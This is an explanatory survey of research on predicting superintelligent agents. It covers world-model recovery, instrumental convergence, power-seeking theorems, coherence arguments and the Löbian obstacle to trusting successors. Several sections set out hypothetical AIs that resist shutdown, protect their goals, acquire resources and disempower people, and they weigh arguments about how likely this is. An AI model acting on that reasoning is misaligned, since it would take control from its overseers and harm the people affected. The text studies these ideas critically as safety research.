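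An AI is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of each possible decision there. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, might produce a grounded AI. Its beliefs about other environments may still be wrong, and many internal models will fit everything an observer has seen. The AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the data makes some other decision look better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

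The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how well they work in ordinary conditions, where A succeeds in 40 patients out of 100 and B in 60. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40 in 100 had before. The AI's past behaviour is equally compatible with believing that B will now succeed in 80 patients and A in 20, or that A will succeed in 80 and B in 40. So an observer who knows that it wants the treatment to succeed still can't tell which one it will choose.

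Counting patients shows why. B succeeds in all 40 of the patients who had that blood pressure anyway, and A succeeds in 20 of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at that blood pressure. If all 60 responded to A and none to B, A would succeed in 80 patients overall and B in 40. If all 60 responded to B and none to A, B would succeed in 100 and A in 20.

Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a test. When a treatment either succeeds or fails and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A in favour of B if and only if

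P_B(z, success) + P_A(z, failure) − 1 > 0

Here z is the new blood pressure. P_B(z, success) is the share of all patients in the original data who had that blood pressure and for whom B succeeded, and P_A(z, failure) is the share who had it and for whom A failed. The left side is the smallest lead the AI could believe B has over A. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. With the treatments swapped it is −0.8. Neither is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The full theorem also covers outcomes on a scale and cases where the AI has further information about the patient. Whenever the test fails, the best decision differs among the models that fit the data.

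The test can succeed if the new condition was already common. Suppose that 95 patients in 100 had the new blood pressure from the start, and that B succeeded in 80 of them while A failed in 65. B's smallest possible lead would then be 0.80 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.45, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. Watching the AI in several environments also tends to narrow the range of models it might have.

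An observer can predict much less when nobody can say what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI learns that its patients are different, but not how, no amount of data from the old environment lets an observer rule out any decision. Partial information helps a little. If doctors move the AI to older patients and know that 90 per cent of them have a blood pressure that 40 per cent of the previous patients had, B's smallest possible lead is −0.55, but A's is still −1, the lowest possible value.

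An observer may also be wrong about the goal. In another version of the example, the AI has its own idea of what counts as a healthy patient. If that idea agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the measure shows success, the two figures from the original example fall from −0.4 to −0.64 and from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the doctors' measure, both figures fall to −1, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about its choice.

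The AI's behaviour also doesn't settle how many patients it thinks it harms by choosing B, meaning patients who don't recover but would have recovered with A. B never fails a patient who has the blood pressure in question, so it could harm only the other 20 patients for whom A succeeds. The AI's record in ordinary conditions doesn't show whether B would fail all of them or none, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 20 in 100.

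These results limit predictions of actions more than predictions of outcomes. If the AI understood the new conditions as well as the old ones, an observer could expect it to choose the better treatment without knowing which one it was, just as the passenger trusts the driver to find the airport. Grounding doesn't guarantee that understanding, though a superintelligence might have it.

### Recovering an agent's picture of the world

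Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model. They also proved that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone, and so learn part of what the agent knows. Their world model is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state of the world will lead to each possible next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term more loosely, for everything from video generators to learned simulators.

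The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it is competent, it will usually go for the option that is more likely to work, so its choice reveals something about the odds. By asking many such questions, the observer can estimate the probability P of any particular transition from one state to another. The error is at most

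√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For example, suppose a transition happens half the time and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 steps. The estimate will then be off by at most 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, and its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

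In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The original proof requires the agent to see the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

This is encouraging, because the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people would most need it. But it may not solve the problem of the medical AI. Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a new one. An agent could pursue new goals perfectly in a familiar environment without knowing whether blood pressure affects the disease or the other way round. The recovered model might then not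 help predict what the agent would do once a drug had controlled the blood pressure.

The method also assumes that the agent pursues the goals people give it. A superintelligence with its own goals might pursue the given ones only when that suited its own, and its choices would then mislead anyone who tried to infer its beliefs from them. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. Each method needs two of these three things to find the third, but someone who has only watched a superintelligence act knows only its behaviour.

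## Predicting the means that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's third way of predicting a superintelligence relies on what he calls instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Similarly, a forecaster can guess that a traveller will keep her ticket and stay away from the edge of the platform without knowing where she is going. The forecaster doesn't need to know an agent's goal, but does need to assume that the agent plans well and to have some idea of the range of goals it might have.

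The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a similar argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which set out to refute the idea that an AI with a harmless goal would be harmless. His "drives" are tendencies that come from planning itself. Suppose an AI's only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It predicts how many paperclips would result from each plan and picks the plan with the most. If someone destroyed the AI, there would be fewer paperclips, so it protects itself, although it has no fear of death. If someone gave it a different goal, its future self would stop making paperclips, so it protects its present goal too. It also seeks more metal and energy, and ways to waste less of them.

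Bostrom lists five means that serve almost any goal: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, acquiring resources, better thinking and better technology. Better thinking would help the AI find better plans, and better technology would let it get more paperclips out of the same steel. The goal doesn't have to involve making anything. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats.

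Each of these derivations depends on what the agent predicts in its situation. If the paperclip AI's owners were about to replace it with a machine that made more paperclips, the same reasoning would lead it to allow the replacement. Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy by dividing all possible strategies into two classes, such as those that involve gaining resources and those that don't. If the best strategies for most briefly describable goals fall into the first class, then gaining resources is a convergent strategy. This predicts that an agent's behaviour will fall within a very large class, but not which steps it will take, much as we can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves.

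### Taking from places the agent doesn't care about

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would not bother with ours. If so, a superintelligence with no interest in humans might leave us alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a MIRI paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to examine claims like this.

In their model, the universe consists of n separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent cares only about how things end up, and its utility is a sum over the regions:

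U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ gives the value of that state to the agent. The agent is indifferent to a region if this value is the same whatever happens there. Suppose that people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to it. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Extra resources never take away an option, so they can't make the agent's best plan worse.
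2. Some courses of action in region h pay for themselves, as solar panels do. They return all the resources they use and yield some more.
3. Suppose the agent could use that yield to get a better result in the other regions than it could get without any resources from region h.
4. Then every optimal plan takes resources from region h.

Caring slightly about region h does little to stop the agent from taking the resources there. Suppose the best and worst outcomes in h differ by 5 units of utility, and the agent can get at most 100 units elsewhere without region h's resources. If those resources would raise that maximum above 105, every optimal plan still takes some of them.

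Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in region h, which it doesn't care about. As long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as region h has bits, the agent burns all the bits in region h except perhaps one. If two were left, it could do better by burning one of them to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1, or by burning them instead of a useful bit it had burnt earlier. If the agent does care about region h, it turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. In either case, people who lived there and liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

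The theorems are easy to prove, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would find them trivial. But the model clarifies the disagreement with Tipler. An agent with plentiful resources elsewhere can take ours as well, and would leave them alone only if collecting them used more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely, because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly a hundred million more. They reply similarly to writers who expect a superintelligence to trade with us, since in their model it trades only for as long as trade gets it more than force would.

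The model's agent knows the consequences of everything it might do, which no real agent could. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely. The model therefore shows only that an agent with almost unlimited foresight would strip resources from places it didn't care about if that served its goals. A weaker agent might never find a way to do this, and the model doesn't show how capable an agent would have to be.

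### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what behaviour would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. The agent discounts later rewards at a rate γ between 0 and 1, and when γ is close to 1 it values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward after discounting.

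Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the agent will stay forever. The right door leads to a room from which it can go to any one of three other end states. We don't know the rewards, so we treat them as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. If the agent is so patient that only its final state matters, it will head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right door, so the right door is optimal with probability 3/4.

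If the left door is the agent's off switch, three quarters of these goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off. If the right door led to a thousand end states, the fraction would be 1000/1001. These figures assume a patient agent. An agent that cared only about the next state would be equally likely to prefer either door.

Turner and colleagues didn't have to assume that rewards are independent. They start with any list of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. For example, the numbers 10, 5, 2 and 0 can go on the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 lands on the left in six of these and on the right in 18. The general theorem guarantees only that, if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many arrangements favour the larger side as the smaller.

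They also defined a measure of power:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the best policy would earn starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over all the goals in question, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, if rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, the left end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, which doesn't have to involve power over anyone.

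The theorem can also imply that caution is optimal. It suggests that a robot crossing a room should usually avoid immediately breaking a vase, because a broken vase closes off options. In Pac-Man, it implies that avoiding immediate death is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. But in some environments, reaching the most powerful state is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

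In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to do without the assumption that systems are optimal, because no real system is. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can switch it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. For every setting that makes him choose death, two swaps make him choose a fruit instead. If a procedure has n such swaps, at least n times as many rearrangements of its settings favour the larger set of outcomes as the smaller. The procedure doesn't have to be good at finding the best outcome, but it does have to respond to its settings, so one that always goes left can't be retargeted.

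Turner and Tadepalli's main example is another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms full of traps. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms had no effect on it. Go-Explore, a later program, explores much better and is probably far easier to retarget. They expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, because a method is more useful if it works for many tasks.

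In the same game, whether most arrangements of rewards favour survival depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards attach to actions, four fifths of the arrangements favour one of the other four, and the player dies. But most arrangements favour climbing down if the rewards attach to what the player can reach later. Anyone using the theorem to predict survival therefore has to know that the agent's goals concern later results.

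Turner has since come to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI safety. The researcher Richard Ngo told him online that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computing power, and so had little to do with agents that anyone could build. A perfectly designed human, for example, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help anyone predict what people do. Turner disagreed at first but later wrote that Ngo had been right. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. But, as Turner and Tadepalli note, a network may not pursue the rewards that shaped it, so counting reward functions may give a very different result from counting the goals that training produces.

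### Whether a capable agent must maximise anything

Most of these results are about agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky has defended the coherence argument, which is meant to show that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like this. According to the argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept a series of deals that is certain to leave it worse off. Training or competition would eliminate such agents, leaving those that look like maximisers.

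Philosophers call such a series of deals a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with cocoa, then pays a penny for coffee, another for tea, and a third to get its cocoa back. It is now three pennies poorer, and a trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left. No set of numbers fits the agent's preferences, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than cocoa, and cocoa higher than tea.

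Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, objected in 2018 that saying an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour unless one also says what the utility is about. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser if its utility is 1 for every complete history of the world in which it twitches at every moment and 0 for all others, yet it will never gather resources or resist anyone. Even the agent with the cocoa has lost nothing if it values the swapping itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who values doing exactly what they do raises the same difficulty.

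Katja Grace replied in 2021 that an agent with inconsistent goals about the world would have a reason to make them consistent, so there would still be some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Turner accepted that convergence might not follow if one picked utility functions over whole histories uniformly at random, but suggested that most of those with a short description might still favour seeking power. Both replies are reasonable, but they are claims about which goals agents are likely to have, and the money pump provides no evidence about that.

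Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 to a different part of the coherence argument, which relies on the assumption that an agent can always compare two options, either preferring one or valuing them exactly equally. Suppose that somebody has no preference between a job in Leeds and a job in Cardiff, and that adding a small bonus to the Leeds job doesn't change this. He doesn't value the jobs exactly equally, because if he did, the bonus would make him prefer Leeds. But he seems open to exploitation. He might swap Leeds with the bonus for Cardiff, and then Cardiff for Leeds without the bonus. He would have no objection to either swap, but he would end up with a worse option than he started with.

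Thornley answers that the man can follow one extra rule, which is never to choose an option he considers worse than one he has already turned down. Once he has given up Leeds with the bonus, he will refuse Leeds without it. He therefore avoids the loss, even though no set of numbers represents his preferences. Thornley hopes that developers could use similar gaps in an AI's preferences to make it indifferent between being shut down sooner and later, so that it would have no reason to resist shutdown.

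John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent could often do better by committing itself in advance, and that these commitments would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. Sami Petersen answered with a formal decision rule that lets an agent keep its gaps and still avoid every plainly worse result. So a capable agent doesn't have to become a maximiser to avoid the money pump. Training might still produce a maximiser, depending on the method. Thornley's kind of agent is also harder to predict, because its next choice can depend on what it turned down earlier.

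### From useful means to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments for AI catastrophe often treat three claims as one (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). The first is that certain means would help achieve many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will pursue those means. The argument for catastrophe also needs the third, that agents will pursue these means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

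A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that this restraint comes from Thorstad's values, which a superintelligence might not share. That is true, but the prediction then depends on the AI lacking those values, and instrumental convergence gives no reason to think it will. Thorstad accepts that developers may get an AI's goals somewhat wrong, but nobody would need to fear an AI whose only error was to value people drinking green tea slightly too much. He points to chatbots that readily explain why one shouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, although an explanation is limited evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

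Thorstad also criticises the way Turner and colleagues count goals. Suppose someone replaces the off switch with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two doors, putting ten end states behind the left door instead of one would make the left door optimal with probability 10/13. Thorstad argues that a defender could accept this result, but then developers could prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. Or she could object that a sensible agent would see all that sheep-counting as much the same, but then it no longer matters that being off is a single state in the model.

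This is a strong objection to relying on the number of states alone. The best reply is to count only outcomes that differ in ways that matter for the agent's goal. In the real world, a running system can probably reach far more of these than a switched-off one. But the forecaster then has to know something about the goal, which she had hoped to avoid.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show what that agent will do. He thinks well of helping an old lady across the road and very badly of robbing her. If those two values were swapped, he would be a robber, but that possibility doesn't make him likely to rob her. Considering blackmail and murder as well adds more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous as a result. The number of such rearrangements is evidence of how an agent will behave only if the process that gave the agent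 its values could easily have produced them.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for the training process. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and proved under simplifying assumptions that an agent with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it still relies on assumptions about how likely training is to produce each of the remaining goals. Thorstad could say that good training data makes the harmful ones much less likely.

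Agents with randomly chosen desires may show fewer common tendencies than Bostrom expected. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that such agents tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires, and make choices that give them more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards seeking power. A bias towards having options doesn't imply a bias towards getting rid of people. Thorstad reports that Gallow argues disempowering humans might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

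Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent that abandons a goal makes no mistake about means and ends. But the forecast that agents will try to keep their goals doesn't depend entirely on such a requirement, because an agent that ranks possible futures by its present goal will usually prefer a future in which it still has that goal.

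Another difficulty is that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that neither supports dangerous convergence. The probability account might cause trouble because an agent that compares its options could agree that power would be useful and still have no reason to seek it. For example, taking over a power station makes an agent more likely to get a cup of tea than doing nothing would, but it may be a worse plan than switching on the kettle.

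### How strong a prediction the theorems support

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proves the most general theorems so far in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence argument for this. He doesn't assume that it adds up rewards over time or that the world divides into regions. Each position an agent can choose gives it access to certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. He calls an agent "random" if its utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no possible set of utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

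How likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions depends on what "more powerful" means:

| What the more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other position offers, and at least one more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Every lottery that the other offers, with room to change the odds further in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
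| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely as not to choose it |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

Survival usually fits one of the first two rows, because a dead agent can't affect anything and a living one could normally get the same result by doing nothing. Free information is never a disadvantage either, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit the second row if they do help with every goal.

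Gallow objects that if one defines power as an ability to get what one wants with no drawbacks, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also predict how agents deal with drawbacks. In the second row, any such agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the better position.

But few real choices fit any of the rows, because most ways of gaining one ability involve giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An easily pleased agent, which values nine outcomes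 at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict which position it will choose.

The theorems therefore support some predictions much better than others. If a superintelligence has goals about the future of the world and plans well, one can expect it to prefer running to being switched off, and to prefer more of any all-purpose resource to less, as long as it gives up little for these things and they don't conflict with its goals. The theorems support the prediction that it will prefer to keep its present goals nearly as well. They don't show how much it would sacrifice for any of these things, which depends on its goals and its alternatives.

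They offer much less support for predicting that a superintelligence would disempower people. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give in to any of the others, each has complete power over the toppings. One agent's power does reduce another's when they want different things and won't give way, which seems a fair description of humans and a superintelligence with goals of its own.

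The prediction is also stronger for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every maximiser would have reason to seek that power, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a great deal. In a world where many agents hold one another in check, seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things, so the theorems support much weaker predictions. Whether the first superintelligence would have such an opportunity depends on how far ahead of its rivals it was, and we can't determine that by counting goals.

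## How an agent could trust a successor it cannot simulate

Bostrom expects most agents to want to keep their goals and to think better. Such an agent may have to decide whether to replace itself with a smarter version. Vinge's law means it can't make this decision by working out everything the new version would do. According to Vinge's principle, whoever builds a smarter agent must therefore approve its design without knowing its exact future actions.

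Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust an agent whose outputs one can't compute. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* uses Deep Blue as an example. IBM's programmers decided to run it without knowing what it would play against Kasparov. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified the more abstract belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. The agent may even be oneself. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute can't know what she will think, because then she wouldn't need the minute, but she has to believe that her further thoughts will aim at winning.

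### Why MIRI made this a research problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) included Vingean reflection among the six research topics they set out for MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They thought people would probably create a superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that improved itself or designed a successor. The result would then depend on how well the original system judged its own changes. They also looked for problems that people couldn't safely leave to an AI, and this is one of them, because an AI that may misjudge its successors is a poor choice to work out how to judge them.

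They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Programmers can already verify that a drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement. A general running a whole war has far more freedom to invent unexpected strategies, which no list of approved moves would cover. Game theorists often solve problems by backward induction, working back from the last decision to the present. That doesn't help here, because the planner would have to work out what its smarter successor would do in every situation. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that the usual model of agents that maximise expected utility also fails to respect Vinge's principle.

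AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, avoids the problem of trusting a successor by assuming that its future self will go on maximising expected utility. A real AI would be part of the physical world, where people could interfere with it and it could alter its own code. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) therefore treats an agent's future self as part of its environment. The agent has to convince itself that this future self will behave well.

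MIRI began with formal logic because engineers often use it when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. A self-improving AI might need to be even more reliable than an aircraft, since small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that those goals would survive a million rewrites intact would be about 37 per cent.

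### The Löbian obstacle

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check any proof written in it. Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple agent that acts on proofs in such a system, T, which could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests another action, along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it is not.

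Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can be sure that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback, in expectation, without knowing what it will do. Now suppose that the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, which has a cleverer source of suggestions and a fallback that is at least as good. The agent needs a proof in T that the replacement is good enough. The natural proof goes like this:

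1. The successor will either use its fallback or take an action that it has proved in T to be at least as good. The agent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
2. If the successor uses its fallback, the result is good enough.
3. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it really is at least as good.
4. So the result is good enough whatever the successor does.

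The agent gets stuck at step 3, where it has to show, using only T, that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true. When the agent acts on a proof of its own in T, it already has the proof and needs only the conclusion. The successor hasn't found its proofs yet, and an agent that found them all in advance would be doing the successor's thinking for it.

Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, rules this out. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S. To approve the successor, the agent would therefore already need a proof in T that every action the successor might take is at least as good as the fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback would then have to be the worst possible policy.

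The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if T proves L, then S". The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic.

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", because that is L.
2. T can also confirm that a proof is valid, so it proves that T proves L. Putting these together, T proves S.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
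4. Now suppose that T also proves "if T proves S, then S". It follows that T proves "if T proves L, then S".
5. But that sentence is L. So T proves L, and therefore T proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Adding an axiom to T which states that everything the extended system proves is true would not fix the problem, because the extended system would then prove every statement, including that a disastrous action is safe.

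*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent would approve the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. The agent that relies on T doesn't tile. It can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

### A chain of weaker successors

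The simplest way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that T₆ is trustworthy, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any more successors in this way.

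Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the chain would still end. Each agent might be faster and have better ideas than the last, but it could prove less. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a critical essay, notes that this would look like a major problem for a person building an AI if she could trust only one whose reasoning system was strictly weaker than her own.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares found that the machine can't prove that a new version using the same proof system is trustworthy. They also found that it can't prove that a rewrite is better than staying unchanged, because it can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement,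 so the unchanged machine might, by luck, adopt the best possible policy.

A stronger system can be used to justify trust in a weaker one in real software as well as on paper. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the step from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity bigger than any that the system's ordinary axioms guarantee. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. The project did run into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from polymorphism, a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object.

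### An agent that trusts itself too much

An agent with unlimited trust in its future self can also fail to achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

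They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that relies on ZFC avoids it because it can't prove that its future self's conclusions will be true, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The same limit that stops an agent from approving a harmless copy of itself also protects it from a foolish delay. A good remedy has to let the agent approve the copy without also letting it justify the delay.

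A deadline would solve this case, because the agent would have to press the button at the last step and could safely wait until then. But an agent with an open-ended goal may have no last step to reason backwards from.

### Keeping the chain going

In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. An agent that uses T₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The chain never has to end because the numbers go up instead of down.

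However, each theory can show that the next one is reliable only for conclusions that something holds at every time, where a computer could check any particular time. "At no time will the AI have destroyed the world" can take this form if the world is computable. The restriction excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", because no amount of waiting would prove it false.

Many decisions don't seem to have the right form either, since they compare the total value of two plans over an endless future. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to rewrite such comparisons for an agent that gives less and less weight to later rewards. If the weights shrink fast enough, the rewards after a given date can add only a known maximum to the total, so a computer can check the comparison one date at a time. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

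The logician Nik Weaver changed the logic instead, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). All the agents in his system reason in the same way but have different criteria for when they may act. The criteria appear to get stricter with each successor, so each agent can accept the next one's. But they depend on quantities that have no definite values, which makes the criteria effectively equivalent. Weaver suggests thinking of the first of these quantities as some unspecified very large number. He acknowledges that the system is nonstandard, and he doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has any standard solution. Anyone who can't make sense of a number with no definite value has little reason to accept that this system justifies trusting a successor.

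### Giving up certainty about oneself

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal system which is expressive enough can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could write "this sentence is false" in it and derive a contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had replaced truth with probability. They considered a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself, and showed that it could satisfy the following rule for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

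if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

For example, if the system's probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is between 0.6 and 0.8.

A version of the liar sentence shows how this avoids contradiction. Let G be "the probability of G is less than one half". If the system gave G a probability below one half, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of G, which would make the probability 1. If it gave G a probability above one half, it would be certain that G was false, which would make the probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. This doesn't lead to a contradiction because the system can be certain that the probability is within any given margin of one half, however small, but not that it is exactly one half.

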